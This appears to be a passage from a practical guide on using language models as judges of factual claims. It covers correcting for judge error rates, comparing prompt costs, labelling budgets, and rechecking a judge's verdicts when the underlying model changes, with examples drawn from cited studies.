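A judge's error rates can change when a different model writes the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction, q₀ + q₁ − 1, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Dividing by 0.09 turns a 3-point error in the share marked true into a 33-point error in the estimate. In this test, using one set of error rates for both models led to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A team comparing two models should label claims from both.

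*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor commercial AI agents, shows that nobody can correct a reported failure rate of 0% without human labels. If labels show that a scorer catches 20% of false claims, and it flags none of 1,000 claims, the real share of false claims is probably below 1.5%. If nobody has measured the scorer's catch rate, the real share could be almost anything.

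### Count the calls and the cost

Suppose each document has 3,000 tokens, and a provider charges $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million tokens of output (invented prices). The publisher has 20,000 claims and two candidate set-ups.

| | Terse Boolean prompt, one call | Numeric prompt with quotation and reasoning, five calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens per call | 3,200 | 3,400 |
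| Output tokens per call | 1 | 300 |
| Input cost | $64 | $340 |
| Output cost | $0.10 | $150 |
| Total | $64 | $490 |

If the provider charges for the prompt only once when a program requests five replies together, the second total falls to $218. If the model's built-in reasoning uses 1,000 tokens before its one-word reply and the provider bills for those tokens, the first total, for the terse set-up, rises to $164.

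Whether the longer prompt is worth the money depends on how many more false claims it catches. Suppose 4,000 of the claims are false, and the longer prompt accepts 25% of them while the terse prompt accepts 30%. The longer prompt then catches 200 more false claims for an extra $426, or about $2 each, provided that it accepts as many true claims as the terse prompt does. A small entailment model may be cheaper than either and can be tested the same way.

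The model calls needed for testing are cheap compared with labelling. Running four prompts five times each on 200 claims, then the best prompt five times on the other 200, takes 5,000 calls and would cost at most about $25. If two people each label all 400 claims at four minutes per claim, the work takes about 53 hours in total. It therefore makes sense to spend freely on calls and choose the claims for labelling carefully.

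### Check again when the model changes

A newer or larger model may not be a better scorer. Yang and colleagues used three sets of paired responses to compare neighbouring versions within two model families, with four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. After correction for the 18 tests, the only significant gain was from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion one, on two of the three sets. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

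Two judges can give a model similar accuracy scores but label many of its answers differently, so they aren't interchangeable. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the grader of short answers, up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA changed, but the untrained model's measured accuracy rose only from 41.6% to 46.6%. Many of the changes must have cancelled out or switched an answer between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy.

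Before switching models, the publisher should run the new one on its saved, labelled claims and compare its verdicts with the old scorer's, claim by claim. If the old scorer changes 4% of its verdicts between identical runs and the new one disagrees with it on 12%, variation between runs doesn't fully explain the disagreement, and someone should read the claims on which they differ. The publisher should also retest the old threshold, because the new model may use the scale differently.

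This comparison is possible only while the old model is still available. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce a result in which a trained model won 51.2% of comparisons, but OpenAI had retired the original judge. With a newer judge, the figure was 37.7%. They had also replaced some other unavailable parts, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the change of judge.
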